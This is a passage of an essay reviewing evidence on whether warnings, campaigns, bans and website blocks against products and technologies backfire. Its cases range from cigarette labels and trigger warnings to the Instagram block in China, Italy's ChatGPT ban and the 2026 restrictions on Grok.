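Finally, people who say a protest has backfired may benefit from saying so. Bertram's statement that Londoners were "voting with their fingers" was aimed at regulators as much as customers. Years later, leaked records showed that Uber had sought to use violence against its own drivers to win support, according to ICIJ. Mellor (2022), in *‘Violence guarantees success’*, reports text messages in which Kalanick appeared to suggest this. The messages show what Kalanick believed, but in France the violence was followed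 by the arrests and the end of UberPOP.

### How often suppression backfires

To know how much campaigners should worry, we would need to know what share of all attempts backfire, including those nobody heard about. No such figure exists for protests against technologies, but there is a rare one for attempts to hide information.

Since 2014 Europeans have been able to ask Google to remove certain links from search results for their names. Some British news organisations responded by publishing lists of their own articles whose links Google had removed. In *The Right to be Forgotten in the Media*, Xue, Magno and colleagues (2016) identified the 80 people who had made the requests behind 103 of 283 such articles. They compared the attention each person received in the two months before and after the lists appeared.

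Google had no usable search data for 58 of the 80 people, mostly because so few users looked them up. Searches rose for 10 of the other 22 and fell for 12. Twitter mentions rose for 20 of the 44 people with data and fell for 24. Chance alone would produce a roughly even split, so there is no sign of a general Streisand effect. The average increase on Twitter was about ninefold, against an average decrease of a little over twofold, so a few people may have experienced a real Streisand effect. But a rise from two tweets to 18 is also ninefold, and the researchers accept that even their clearest cases could be random noise. The lists also gave links without the requesters' names, which made them less likely to backfire than a public accusation.

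Vu and colleagues also describe the Streisand effect as relatively rare and associate it mainly with disputes over free speech. It may be rare because a large backfire usually needs someone who can publicise the attempted censorship. Jansen and Martin think respected, media-savvy allies are especially useful for this. In 2009, for example, the commodity trader Trafigura obtained a court order that stopped the press from reporting a question in Parliament about toxic waste. The Guardian told its readers that it was under a gag order it could not describe, Twitter users identified the company and the question overnight, and Trafigura gave up by midday. Few people who face legal threats have the support of a national newspaper. *Censorship is Futile* (2014) strongly supports using the effect against governments, but calls it "by no means a panacea" and says that resisting censorship also takes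 activists and technical tools.

Uber was well equipped to exploit the protests. It had money for discounts, a new service ready to launch and a manager with a striking percentage to give reporters. *How Uber seized media high ground amid cab protest* (2014), from the British management institute CMI, attributes much of the outcome to the company's clever timing. A small minicab firm would have been less likely to benefit from a protest against it, because it could not have afforded the adverts or easily handled a rush of new customers.

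## Warnings that attract and warnings that deter

Hostile reviews and book bans won readers mainly by making people aware of a book. A warning might also make people want something they already know about. Many parents suspect that forbidding a video game makes it more exciting. If campaigns against technologies have the same effect, they could increase adoption of even a famous product. In the adoption formula, the warning would raise willingness as well as awareness.

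Researchers have tested warnings on films, games, records, medicines and cigarettes. Adoption here means watching, playing, buying or using the product, though many of the experiments measured only how much people said they wanted it.

The best-known explanation is reactance, a response to threatened freedom that a ban can provoke. Psychologist Jack Brehm, who described it in 1966, thought that such a threat causes an unpleasant tension and that doing the forbidden thing is the most direct way to relieve it. Reactance should be strongest when the choice matters to the person and the pressure is obvious, and it should not occur if nobody's freedom is threatened.

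Psychologists call it a forbidden-fruit effect when a warning or age limit makes something more attractive. Reactance can produce this effect, but so can curiosity. Someone who reads "you may find this disturbing" may look to find out what it is. A warning can also attract people by describing what it covers. A label warning of extreme violence appeals to people who like violent films, and a patient may take a long list of side effects as a sign that a drug is strong.

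What campaigners can do about a warning that attracts people depends on why it attracts them. If it provokes reactance, they could stop telling people what to do. If it arouses curiosity, they could describe the harm in enough detail that people no longer need to look for themselves. But if it accurately describes something that part of the audience wants, better wording will not help much.

### Labels on films, games and records

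In Bushman and Stack's *Forbidden fruit versus tainted fruit* (1996), 360 American college students read one-paragraph descriptions of twelve invented television films. Some descriptions carried a warning in capital letters, surrounded by asterisks. The warnings made violent films more attractive.

Nije Bijvank and colleagues (2009), in *Age and Violent-Content Labels Make Video Games Forbidden Fruits for Youth*, ran a similar study with 310 Dutch children aged 7 to 17 and twelve invented games. HealthDay reports that restrictive age labels made games more attractive to children of all ages, and that violence labels did too, especially for boys. According to Fox News' *Study*, the violence labels attracted children who tended to defy rules more strongly, as reactance theory predicts. The age labels are harder to interpret. They threaten a child's freedom without describing the game, so their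 appeal suggests reactance, but a ten-year-old may also assume that games for 16-year-olds are better.

A 2003 meta-analysis by Bushman and Joanne Cantor found a small forbidden-fruit effect overall. The average effect size was 0.25 among male participants and almost zero (0.003) among female participants.

In *Effects of Media Ratings on Children and Adolescents*, Gosselt, De Jong and Van Hoof (2012) noted a weakness in most of these experiments, which gave participants very little information about the film or game and a very conspicuous warning. In a shop, the cover is full of pictures and text, and the label is a small symbol in the corner. They therefore showed 657 Dutch pupils the covers of real but little-known films and games, with the usual symbols at their normal size, and asked for scores out of ten.

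The age symbols made no difference to the pupils' average ratings, which were 6.00 without a symbol, 6.02 when the symbol meant the pupil was old enough and 6.01 when it meant the pupil was too young. The symbols also had no effect among the 270 pupils who scored high on both rebelliousness and thrill-seeking. The sample was large enough to give an 85% chance of detecting the smallest effect that Bushman and Cantor had reported for young people.

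At least some of the pupils must have noticed the symbols, because those aged 9 to 11 gave lower ratings to covers with symbols for violence, sex and bad language (6.12 against 6.45). A limitation is that each pupil sat alone at a laptop, and labels might influence children more when they talk about games with their friends.

In an experiment reported in *The effects of parental advisory labels on adolescent music preferences*, Christenson (1992) showed 145 American children aged 11 to 15 real album covers and found that the "Parental Advisory" label made the albums less attractive to them. In a 2005 Gallup poll of 549 American teenagers, 74% said such labels had no effect on whether they bought music, 23% said a label made them less likely to buy it, and 3% said more likely. Teenagers may not know or admit what influences them, but a strong forbidden-fruit effect would be surprising if only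 3% reported it.

There is some evidence outside the laboratory that warnings attract people. In 1977 Herman and Leyens found that films shown on Belgian television with content warnings drew more viewers than films without them. Films with sex scenes may well draw more viewers even without a warning, so the comparison cannot show how much of the difference the warnings caused.

Gosselt and colleagues suspect that the earlier results came from combining a prominent warning with a brief description. If so, opposition campaigns against obscure products may resemble the artificial experiments more than the realistic one. Someone who first hears of a technology from a headline calling it dangerous knows almost nothing else about it. Someone who has used it for a year has plenty of other information, more like a pupil looking at a full cover.

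### Side effects and delay

All these participants answered immediately. In *Warnings of Adverse Side Effects Can Backfire Over Time*, Steinhart, Carmon and Trope (2013) examined what happens when time passes between a warning and the use of a product. In one of their four studies, 71 Israeli smokers saw an advert for an unfamiliar cigarette brand. Half saw a version that also warned of the risks of smoking. Everybody could then order packs at $2 each, for delivery either within a day or in three months. In another study, 74 women saw an advert for an artificial sweetener, with or without a health warning, and could order it either at once or two weeks later.

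| Average number of packs ordered | Advert without a warning | Advert with a warning |
|---|---|---|
| Cigarettes, delivery within a day | 3.00 | 0.75 |
| Cigarettes, delivery in three months | 0.87 | 5.16 |
| Sweetener, offered at once | 5.50 | 0.33 |
| Sweetener, offered two weeks later | 0.80 | 2.92 |

The warnings cut orders by three quarters or more when there was no delay. With a delay, people who had seen a warning ordered several times as much as those who had not.

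Steinhart and colleagues think that a warning tells people about a danger but also makes an advert seem more honest, because the seller has admitted a drawback. People tend to think about distant events in general terms, so with time the details of the danger matter less and the impression of honesty matters more. A study of 76 men who saw an advert for a hair-loss drug supports this account. Among men who answered immediately, a warning about weight gain made the drug less attractive and did not change how trustworthy they found the advert. Two weeks later, the advert scored 4.88 for trustworthiness on a seven-point scale with the warning and 3.35 without it, and the warning made the drug more attractive.

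This resembles the experiments in which readers forgot a critic's complaint about an unknown novel but remembered its name. These customers, however, came away with more confidence in the seller.

The results are striking but fragile. The groups averaged fewer than 20 people, and orders varied so much within groups that a few large ones may account for much of the difference. The effects are very large, about 0.8 standard deviations for the cigarettes with late delivery, but several comparisons only just reached statistical significance. Findings like these often shrink when the study is repeated with more people. Participants thought they were placing real orders, which is better evidence than ratings, but the researchers never delivered anything.

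Even if the effect is real, it probably has little to do with protests. The warnings were part of adverts that also praised the product, and they made the seller look honest. A campaign group's leaflet doesn't make the company look honest unless the company repeats the warning itself.

### Trigger warnings

A trigger warning is a notice that what follows may remind people of a painful experience. It doesn't forbid anything, so any attraction it causes is more likely to come from curiosity than from reactance. In *Students' Beliefs About Trigger Warnings*, 48% of students thought a warning would lead them to avoid the material, 30% thought it would make no difference, and 22% thought it would draw them in.

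Trigger warnings don't seem to make people avoid material. *A Meta-Analysis of the Efficacy of Trigger Warnings* (Bridgland, Jones and Bellet, 2023) found that warnings either made no difference to whether people engaged with the material or, in particular circumstances, made them engage with it more. Five of the twelve studies in the analysis measured avoidance, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *Caution*. Engagement rose when people chose between articles with and without a warning, according to the British Psychological Society's *Do trigger warnings work as intended?* (2023). A warning makes an item stand out only when there are others to choose from.

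The analysis covers a narrow kind of warning. It left out general age ratings such as PG-13, and most of its studies took place in a single session with adults, according to The Mental Elf's *Trigger warnings*.

Bridgland later studied warnings in daily life because, as she told PsyPost in *Trigger warnings spark curiosity more than caution, new research indicates*, people in a laboratory may feel obliged to look at whatever the researchers show them. For a week, 261 people aged 17 to 25 kept a diary of the trigger warnings they saw. Nearly 90% of those who saw one still viewed the content, and said they did so out of curiosity, according to Flinders University's *Curiosity killed the trigger warning* (2025). Bridgland describes a forbidden-fruit effect and suggests that a warning as short as "TW" leaves a gap in people's knowledge that they want to fill.

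The diary study is good evidence that trigger warnings keep few young people away, but it provides no evidence that they increase viewing, because it did not compare these posts with similar ones that had no warning. The warnings deterred a few people if 95% look at such posts without a warning, but attracted some if only 80% do.

### Cigarette packs

Cigarette warnings are a harder test for reactance theory. Smokers see them every time they take out the pack, many find them irritating, and researchers can follow smokers for months to see whether they quit. Practically everyone already knows about cigarettes, so the warnings can hardly attract new smokers by raising awareness.

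*Pictorial cigarette pack warnings* (Noar, Hall and colleagues, 2015) combined 37 experiments on 33,613 participants and found that warnings with pictures worked better than text-only warnings on 12 of 17 outcomes. But most of these outcomes were reactions and intentions, and Noar and colleagues note that a review limited to smoking behaviour had found no evidence of an effect.

The American College of Cardiology's *Pictorial Cigarette Pack Warnings and Smoking Behavior* (2016) describes a trial in which picture warnings led more smokers to try to quit than text warnings did. Researchers randomly assigned 2,149 smokers in California and North Carolina to have either pictures or the usual text on their packs for four weeks. In the picture group, 40% tried to quit, compared with 34% in the text group. By the end, 5.7% of the picture group had not smoked for at least a week, compared with 3.8%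 of the text group. Because the assignment was random, the text group is a good counterfactual for the picture group, but the trial had no group without warnings to compare them with.

In *Does Reactance against Cigarette Warning Labels Matter?*, Cho, Thrasher and colleagues (2016) asked 4,072 smokers in Australia, Canada, Mexico and the United States how angry, annoyed and irritated the warnings made them feel, then checked four months later who had tried to quit. The angrier smokers were more likely to have tried, which is the opposite of what we would expect if reactance made warnings backfire. They were also more likely to avoid looking at the warnings and to put off a cigarette because of them.

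Smokers who were already worried may have been both more irritated by the warnings and more ready to quit, so the anger itself may not have helped. Cho and colleagues interpret the anger as a sign of concern. Even so, the result suggests that an angry response to a campaign doesn't prove the campaign is backfiring.

The broadest review, *A systematic review and network meta-analysis of population-level interventions* (Akter, Rahman and colleagues, 2024), covers 476 studies of tobacco policies. In the six studies that measured quitting, health warnings raised the odds of it by a factor of 1.86, which would increase a quit rate of 5% to nearly 9%. Anti-smoking campaigns cut the odds of being a smoker by 14%, which would reduce a smoking rate of 20% to about 17.7%. Nearly three quarters of the studies were observational, so other changes in the same years may have inflated these figures. The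 review also found no clear effect of pack warnings on the overall smoking rate. But if warnings generally increased smoking, it would be hard to explain so many results in the other direction.

### Two campaigns aimed at teenagers

Large advertising campaigns resemble opposition campaigns more than labels do, because they repeat a message for years to people who did not ask for it. Two American campaigns seem to have had very different results.

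Between 1998 and 2004, Congress gave nearly $1 billion to the National Youth Anti-Drug Media Campaign, which aimed mainly to discourage marijuana use. For *Effects of the National Youth Anti-Drug Media Campaign on Youths*, Hornik and colleagues (2008) interviewed a nationally representative sample of young people up to four times between 1999 and 2004, with 8,117 in the first round and 5,126 in the last.

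The adverts ran everywhere, so no region could serve as a control group. Hornik and colleagues instead compared young people who recalled seeing many of the adverts with those who recalled few. Teenagers who watch a lot of television may differ in other ways that affect drug use, so the researchers estimated from each person's background how likely they were to report high exposure, and weighted the answers to make the groups similar. They also compared exposure in one survey round with drug use in the next, which reduces the risk that drug use was affecting how many adverts people noticed.

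Most of the analyses showed no effect. But young people who had seen more of the adverts by the third round were slightly more likely to have started using marijuana by the fourth. The association was 0.11 on a scale from −1 to 1, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.00 to 0.22. In one round, exposure also predicted weaker intentions to avoid marijuana. The evidence that the campaign backfired is therefore weak, and much weaker than the evidence that it failed to reduce drug use.

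The "truth" campaign against smoking went national in 2000. According to *The Impact of National Smoking Prevention Campaigns on Tobacco-Related Beliefs*, its adverts showed risk-taking young people who looked as if they might smoke themselves, and who presented facts about the tobacco industry's marketing and its efforts to hide the health effects of smoking.

Smoking among American school students fell from 25.3% in 1999 to 18% in 2002. Farrelly and colleagues (2005), in *Evidence of a Dose-Response Relationship Between "truth" Antismoking Ads and Youth Smoking Prevalence*, attributed about 22% of that fall, or roughly 1.6 percentage points, to the "truth" antismoking campaign. They compared media markets that received different amounts of the advertising and found that smoking fell faster where exposure was higher. Teenagers do not choose how many adverts are broadcast in their city, and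 the comparison does not rely on their memory of seeing them. But heavily exposed cities may have differed from other places in ways the researchers could not fully adjust for, and some of the researchers worked for the foundation that ran the campaign.

By this estimate, most of the decline would have happened without "truth". A later study by Farrelly and colleagues, summarised in *Smoking Initiation Among Young Adults in the United States and Canada, 1998-2010*, followed adolescents from 1997 to 2004 and estimated that "truth" may have kept as many as 450,000 young people from starting to smoke.

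Florida ran its own "truth" campaign from 1998 and then stopped paying for it. *Changes in Youth Cigarette Use* reports that funding for the state's programme fell from $78 million at the start to $1 million by 2003. In repeated telephone surveys of 1,800 young people, smoking kept falling at first after the cuts, but then rose among those aged 16 and over. The surveys had no comparison state, so something else could have caused the rise.

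The benefits may also fade. *Exploring How Exposure to Truth and State-Sponsored Anti-Tobacco Media Campaigns Affect Smoking* found no link between exposure to the adverts in the last year of school and starting to smoke by age 19 or 20. A newer federal campaign did better in the short term, preventing an estimated 348,000 young Americans from starting between 2014 and 2016, according to *Association Between The Real Cost Media Campaign and Smoking Initiation Among Youths*.

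The "truth" campaign may have succeeded where the anti-drug adverts failed because it directed teenagers' resentment of manipulation at the tobacco companies, so that refusing a cigarette became the rebellious choice. The tobacco industry's own campaign at the time, "Think. Don't Smoke", told teenagers what to do, and those who recalled it had stronger intentions to smoke. Hornik and colleagues considered reactance as one explanation for their results and suggested another, that constant adverts against marijuana gave the impression that everyone was using it. That effect would be a problem for any campaign that emphasizes how fast a product is spreading. Neither explanation is secure, because nobody randomly assigned teenagers to one style of campaign or the other, and marijuana and cigarettes differ in many ways.

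### When warnings attract

The source of a warning affects whether it attracts or deters people, but so does its content. Bushman has argued that warnings from authorities attract more people than they repel. In a 1992 experiment by Simmons, 65 British students were more attracted to a rock album after reading that it was the only one declared legally obscene in Great Britain. Yet governments require the warnings on cigarette packs, and these do not seem to attract smokers. Students learn from a censor's verdict that somebody wants to stop them hearing a record, and perhaps that the music is daring, while a picture of a diseased lung gives smokers a reason of their own to stop.

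The wording of a warning can change its effect on interest in the same product. In 1998, Cantor, Harrison and Nathanson gave 374 American children television listings with different rating systems. Only the film industry's ratings, such as "PG-13: Parents Strongly Cautioned", increased interest. Those ratings emphasise who should not watch and give little information about the programme's content. A vague or restrictive warning therefore seems more likely to attract people than a specific description of the harm, although labels that specified violence attracted the Dutch boys who liked violent games.

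The evidence on age is inconsistent. Bushman and Cantor found that labels deterred children under eight, attracted older children and young adults up to about 22, and were less attractive to older adults. Nije Bijvank and colleagues found attraction even at seven, while Gosselt and colleagues found none among pupils aged 13 to 15, who should have been especially susceptible. Labels probably attract adolescents more than adults, but the size of the effect depends heavily on how researchers present the label.

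All the evidence on the effect of delay comes from small studies by Steinhart and colleagues. We cannot learn much about it from smokers, because they see the warning again whenever they reach for a cigarette.

The results probably depend as much on whether researchers measured interest or use as on any of these features. A child can give a forbidden game a high rating, but to play it the child needs money, a shop willing to sell it and parents who don't object. The clearest forbidden-fruit effects come from ratings of invented products, while the best studies of actual smoking found that warnings and campaigns reduced it.

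### Corrections that strengthen a belief

People who say that warnings backfire sometimes cite research on a different subject, the correction of false beliefs. In a 2010 study, Brendan Nyhan and Jason Reifler gave people a news article suggesting that Iraq had possessed weapons of mass destruction before the American invasion. Conservatives who also read a correction became more convinced that the weapons had existed, a result that became known as the backfire effect.

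Later researchers have mostly failed to find the backfire effect. In *The Elusive Backfire Effect*, Wood and Porter (2019) ran five experiments with more than 10,000 people, correcting politicians' claims on 52 subjects, and found no correction that reliably made people believe the false claim more. In *Searching for the backfire effect*, Swire-Thompson, DeGutis and Lazer (2020) reviewed the literature and concluded that the effect is not robust. They blamed part of the confusion on poor measurement. If a survey measures a belief with one unreliable question, some people's answers will move in the wrong direction by chance, and a researcher who looks at enough subgroups may mistake that for a backfire effect.

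Campaigners therefore have little reason to fear that stating a fact will make their audience believe the opposite. But these experiments measured beliefs, and adoption also depends on how people act on them. A smoker can believe the warning on the pack and keep smoking. A teenager can believe a warning that a film is violent and want to see it for that reason, so a warning can increase a film's audience even when people believe it.

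## Bans, blocks and buying before a ban

A warning leaves people free to use a technology, but many opposition campaigns ask a government to ban it or a company to stop supplying it. A ban makes the technology harder to get, which should reduce adoption. But it also makes news, as the library book bans did, and gives existing users a reason to look for a way around it. If people hear about the ban months in advance, some will stock up.

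Most of the evidence is about websites that governments blocked for their own reasons, not about bans that campaigners won. Adoption here means visiting a website or forum, using an app or buying a gun.

### Instagram users and Beijing students

On 29 September 2014, during large protests in Hong Kong, the Chinese government suddenly blocked Instagram on the mainland, reportedly because it was worried about pictures of police using tear gas on the protesters. Anyone there who wanted to keep using the app needed a virtual private network (VPN), a service that routes an internet connection through a computer elsewhere.

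The political scientists Will Hobbs and Margaret Roberts (2018) measured the effect using posts that users had tagged with a location in mainland China. In their sample, about 6,400 people a day posted on Instagram before the block and about 3,400 after it. The 53% who remained were a surprisingly large share in a country where few people had ever used a VPN. One VPN app rose overnight from 1,229th to sixth place among iPhone downloads in China. The users who stayed on Instagram tended to be those with the most to lose, because they had received the most likes and comments.

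Once people had a VPN, they could also open sites that China had blocked for years. Twitter sign-ups on the mainland jumped by more than 600% that day. Twitter use did not jump in Hong Kong, where Instagram still worked, so the protests are unlikely to explain the rise. Chinese-language Wikipedia pages on forbidden political subjects gained about 160,000 views. Hobbs and Roberts call this a gateway effect, in which people learn to evade a block to keep up a habit and then come across other things the government has banned. Most of the new Twitter users had not come for politics, and almost 80% of the accounts they first followed were about entertainment, the arts or sport.

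Instagram itself lost users, so this differs from a Streisand effect. A ban can reduce use of its target and still increase adoption of other banned products.

Hobbs and Roberts expect a gateway effect mainly when a ban is sudden, the product has no good substitute and the authorities do not punish evasion. By contrast, China slowed Google down for years before blocking it in 2014, which gave people time to switch to other services. Within months of the Instagram block, Chinese users reported that VPNs had become harder to use.

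People who have never used a blocked site behave very differently. Chen and Yang (2019), in *The Impact of Media Censorship*, ran an experiment with about 1,400 university students in Beijing. They gave two thirds of the students a free tool for getting round the censorship for 18 months. Nearly half of these students never used it. Among those who received no further encouragement, fewer than 5% used it to read foreign news, according to Stanford SCCEI's *Does Bypassing Internet Censorship in China Change Individual Beliefs, Attitudes, and Behaviors?*

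Chen and Yang also sent some students newsletters about foreign websites, followed by news quizzes with small cash prizes. Over four months, students who had the tool and also received this encouragement went from spending almost no time on the Chinese edition of The New York Times to 5.6 minutes a week. They kept reading after the prizes stopped, and 52% of them later showed interest in paying for a way around the censorship.

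The free tool removed most of the barrier to access, but adoption hardly changed because willingness was so low. The Instagram users were trying to recover something they already enjoyed. The comparison is imperfect because a foreign newspaper is less entertaining than Instagram, but together the two studies suggest that a ban works better before most people have tried a technology than after millions rely on it. News of a ban might encourage some people to try the product, as the newsletters and quizzes did, but those lasted four months and offered prizes, while news of a ban rarely lasts that long and offers none.

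In an interview with Stanford CIS, Roberts explained that internet users are mostly impatient, so making information even slightly harder to reach can have a big effect on what they read. Nobody outside the Chinese government seems to know how many people in China evade its internet controls. GPPi (2026) reports estimates from 3% to 30% of internet users. Even if the highest estimate is right, 70% of users don't use the blocked sites.

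In a case similar to the Instagram block, a Philippine government cybercrime agency blocked the chat platform Discord in September 2026 because the company had not made the concrete commitments the agency wanted, according to Lamiel (2026), in *CICC blocks Discord, apologizes to affected users as agency awaits platform commitments*. The authorities later reversed the ban, but TechRadar's *Proton VPN usage in the Philippines remains high despite the Discord ban being reversed* reports that many people were still using Proton VPN. People can therefore keep using tools for evading a ban after it ends, although VPN use doesn't show whether Discord gained or lost users.

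### YouTube in Pakistan and Turkey

Nabi (2014) makes the strongest claim that blocking backfires. In *Censorship is Futile*, a study of Pakistan and Turkey, he argued that blocking had failed to reduce the use of websites and had made the forbidden material more popular. His figures only partly support this.

Pakistan blocked YouTube in September 2012 over the film *Innocence of Muslims*. Nabi checked archived rankings of the country's most visited websites to see whether people had stopped using it. YouTube was fourth a year before the block and between ninth and 11th in every archived ranking during it, including 11th in July 2014. Nabi nevertheless concluded that the block had not affected its ranking. We cannot tell from the rankings how much use fell. Evading the block was common, and a judge hearing a legal challenge to it remarked that "Every child is accessing YouTube."

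YouTube ranked eighth in Turkey in 2009 and fifth in February 2010, during a block that lasted two and a half years. By September 2011, almost a year after the block ended, it had risen to third. These rankings suggest that many people got round the blocks, though the blocks may still have had an effect.

Nabi's evidence on popularity comes mostly from Google searches. Searches in Pakistan for *Fitna*, another controversial film, rose sharply in the month the authorities blocked YouTube because of it. In Turkey, searches for a Twitter user who published recordings about government corruption peaked in the month the government blocked SoundCloud, an audio site that hosted some of them. Because the figures are monthly, we can't tell whether searches rose before or after each block. Anything controversial enough to provoke a national block would probably have attracted searches without one,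 and Nabi had no comparison group for estimating how many.

He acknowledges several of these limits. In two other Pakistani cases, he could not tell whether the block caused the interest or the reverse. He had daily viewing figures for only one video, a recording that implicated the Turkish prime minister. Its views rose sharply about a month after it appeared, in March 2014, the month Turkey blocked Twitter and YouTube. This is a plausible Streisand effect, but it is a single case, and political interest in the recordings may have been growing anyway.

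### Kiwi Farms over six months

The attempt to shut down the harassment forum Kiwi Farms is closer to an opposition campaign, because members of the public persuaded companies to act. Vu and colleagues also had far better data than Nabi. Searches rose seven-fold and traffic doubled, but both increases ended within days. The table compares them with the rest of the six months the researchers studied.

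| Dates in 2022 | What happened to the forum |
|---|---|
| 1 July to 21 August | Activity grows steadily |
| 22 August | The Twitter campaign begins |
| 3–4 September | Cloudflare drops the forum; searches and traffic jump, but posting falls by about 20% |
| 19–26 September | The forum is offline |
| 27 September to 22 October | It returns |
| 23–29 October | It is offline again after a major network company blocks it |
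| November and December | It is mostly stable, with posts and traffic at about half their earlier level |

People posted less even on the days when attention peaked. Many of the extra visitors were probably curious about the controversy.

Vu and colleagues counted 1,488 newcomers who posted after Cloudflare's decision, and they think the publicity attracted many of them. But their figures show no increase in recruitment over the whole period. The number of people who had ever posted on the forum grew by roughly 37 a day, from about 55,300 on 1 July to 57,200 just before the campaign. It then grew by about 15 a day, to 59,100 by the end of December, which is close to the forum's average rate since 2013. The two weeks offline explain only a small part of this slowdown. The publicity may have attracted a burst of new members in September, but the forum would probably have gained more people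 that autumn if nobody had attacked it.

The statistic that about 87% of casual users left also exaggerates the campaign's success. The researchers divided everyone who had posted since 2013 into a core of about 5,200 people and some 52,000 casual users, then checked who posted again after 3 September 2022. Many of the casual users had probably lost interest years earlier. The halving of posts and traffic is a better measure of the campaign's effect.

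Some of the lost activity moved to the messaging app Telegram while the forum was down. At times in October and November, the two together carried more messages than the forum alone had before the campaign. Most members returned when the forum did, and Telegram activity gradually declined. The forum's main rival did not gain noticeably.

The campaigners also gave up sooner than the forum's operator. They posted nearly 900 tweets on 25 August, fewer than 100 a day a few weeks later and almost none two weeks after that. The operator kept looking for new suppliers and building his own defences. After the six months, the forum suffered further interruptions but at some point regained its earlier level of activity. In 2023 it spent several months mainly on the dark web, which ordinary browsers cannot reach. Restricting access reduced adoption for at least four months despite the publicity, but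 a determined operator could undo much of the effect once the pressure eased.

### Italy's ban on ChatGPT

On 31 March 2023, Italy's data protection authority announced a ban on ChatGPT. It argued that OpenAI had no legal basis for collecting personal data on a huge scale to train the system. The ban lasted about four weeks and ended after OpenAI responded to the authority's concerns.

Kreitmeir and Raschky (2023) reported the best-known finding about the ban in *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology*, but have since replaced it. They used public records from the code-hosting site GitHub to compare software developers in Italy with those in Austria and France, and reported that Italian developers' output fell by around 50% in the first two working days and then recovered. The 50% figure measured only the chance that a developer would release a finished version of a program,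 and covered only developers who listed an employer or other organisation. Broader measures of activity showed no clear change, so the finding is limited evidence that developers already depended heavily on ChatGPT.

The paper that replaced it, *The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI* (Kreitmeir and Raschky, 2024), covers more than 36,000 developers and adds Spain to the comparison. It uses difference-in-differences over the four working days before the ban and the four after it. The ban had no significant effect on developers' overall output, although they resolved fewer GitHub issues (bug reports and other tasks). Less experienced developers (those with accounts created in 2017 or later) were about 10% more likely to produce something in the first two working days after the ban, and project owners accepted more of their suggested changes. Kreitmeir and Raschky think beginners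 may have been losing time to wrong answers from ChatGPT that they could not spot, or that it may have distracted them.

Developers' output is a poor measure of adoption, because a developer might have kept using ChatGPT through a VPN or switched to another tool, such as GitHub's AI coding assistant, which still worked in Italy. The study's evidence on evasion is more relevant. Kreitmeir and Raschky used trends in other EU countries to estimate what would have happened in Italy without the ban. On the first working day of the ban, Italian searches about VPNs were 52 points higher than expected on Google's 100-point scale. The difference averaged 21 points over the week and gradually faded, perhaps because people had found what they needed. Use of a hard-to-block version of Tor, a network that hides its users' locations, rose by nearly 10%, while use of the ordinary version barely changed.

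Some Italians were trying to get round the ban, but neither paper counted how many succeeded or how many people used ChatGPT before and after it. The ban may have introduced new users to ChatGPT, driven others away for good, or done both. ChatGPT was only four months old at the time, and many more people rely on AI systems now, so the Instagram case suggests a sudden block today would lead to much more evasion.

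### The restrictions on Grok

In early January 2026, users of the social network X shared sexualised images of real people that they had made with Grok, Elon Musk's chatbot. AP News (2026) reported on 9 January that Grok's image generation had been restricted after an international backlash.

Grok then had its best month so far. The analytics firm Similarweb estimated that downloads rose from 11 million in December to roughly 16 million in January, as reported by Aigazine (2026). Monthly users rose from about 47 million to just over 60 million. Grok entered the worldwide top ten of Apple's app store for the first time, with an estimated seven million downloads there, according to Appfigures' *Another Billion Dollar Month* (2026).

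Grok had already been growing for months, so these figures alone don't show a backfire. Downloads had risen by 11.7% in December and monthly users by 13.8%, Aigazine reports. Grok's share of the chatbot app market had reached 15.2%, up from 1.6% a year earlier, according to Fortune (2026). If December's growth rates had continued, Grok would have had about 12.3 million downloads and 53.5 million users in January. That leaves about 3.7 million downloads and 6.5 million users to explain.

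Publicity may well account for some of that. People who had never heard of Grok saw it in the news, and others may have wanted to make the kind of images critics were complaining about. But new features or marketing could also have contributed, and growth rates vary from month to month. The restriction covered only image generation, so it was much milder than a ban. Monthly totals also combine the days before 9 January with the three weeks after it. Daily downloads would show whether growth sped up when the scandal broke, when the restriction began, or at neither point. The monthly figures show only that the scandal and the restriction together did not stop Grok from growing worldwide.

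### Guns and the fear of new controls

A ban usually takes time to become law, so people can buy the product while politicians are still debating it. The best-measured examples of this are American gun sales. The United States has no complete national record of these sales, so researchers estimate them from the number of background checks on buyers.

Emilio Depetris-Chauvin (2015) studied gun purchases around the 2008 presidential election, when many gun owners expected Barack Obama to tighten the law if he won. He compared monthly purchases with Obama's odds in betting markets and found that demand rose as Obama's chances improved. The effect was larger than that of the worsening economy. Fear of future gun control seemed to explain part of the increase, while the evidence for racial prejudice as a motive was less conclusive.

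A similar rush followed the murder of 20 children and six adults at Sandy Hook Elementary School in December 2012, after which Obama called for new gun controls. Phillip Levine and Robin McKnight (2017) estimated that Americans bought about three million more guns than expected over the next five months. They also estimated that greater exposure to guns led to about 60 more accidental deaths, a third of them among children. Some people probably bought guns because the massacre had frightened them, not because of the proposed controls. In April 2013 the Senate rejected the main proposals.

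A rush like this can consist of early purchases, extra purchases or both. Suppose a shop normally sells 100 guns a month, but sells 200 a month for three months because customers expect a ban. The ban then fails. If the shop sells nothing for the next three months, its customers have only bought earlier, and the rush has added no guns. If it instead sells 70 a month for those three months before returning to normal, it loses 90 of the 300 additional sales, and the other 210 are extra. A researcher who stopped counting when the rush ended would get the same result in both cases.

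Depetris-Chauvin argued that the purchases around the 2008 election permanently increased the number of guns in circulation, rather than just happening earlier than they otherwise would have. If so, the prospect of gun control backfired by increasing gun ownership, although gun owners were reacting more to a politician's expected policy than to a protest campaign.

If a ban passes, the shop in the example would sell 300 additional guns beforehand and then lose 100 sales every month. From the fourth month of the ban, its total sales would be lower than if there had been no ban. The worst result for campaigners is a ban that is credibly threatened but never passes, because people rush to buy and nothing reduces sales later.

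### When people could stock up on software

Guns last for decades, and gun laws often let owners keep what they already have. But most AI systems run on the supplier's computers, so someone who signs up for a chatbot the week before a ban loses access when the supplier turns it off. A rush to open accounts would do little to protect people from the ban, although it could leave a company with more customers if the proposed ban failed.

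People have more reason to stock up on a product before a ban if it works without its supplier. Some developers publish the weights of their AI models, the numbers that determine how a trained model behaves, and anyone with suitable hardware can download them and keep using them. Downloading costs much less than buying a gun, so the threat of a ban could lead many people to save a copy that they never run. Researchers would have to count the model's users, because counting downloads would exaggerate the effect.

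Companies could also act early. A developer that expected limits on AI chips might stockpile chips, and one that expected limits on training might start a large project sooner. A law that exempted existing models would strengthen the incentive to start early, much as exempting guns already in private hands encourages people to buy one before a ban.

Long notice before a ban gives users time to find a substitute, but also time to stock up. Italy's authority announced its ban on ChatGPT on a Friday and blocked it by the next day. This left almost no time for a rush, but it cut people off in the middle of their work, which is when Hobbs and Roberts expect the most evasion. Short notice is probably better for products that people can store, and longer notice for online services that they use every day.

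## Boycotts, counter-buying and the 2026 dispute over ChatGPT and Claude

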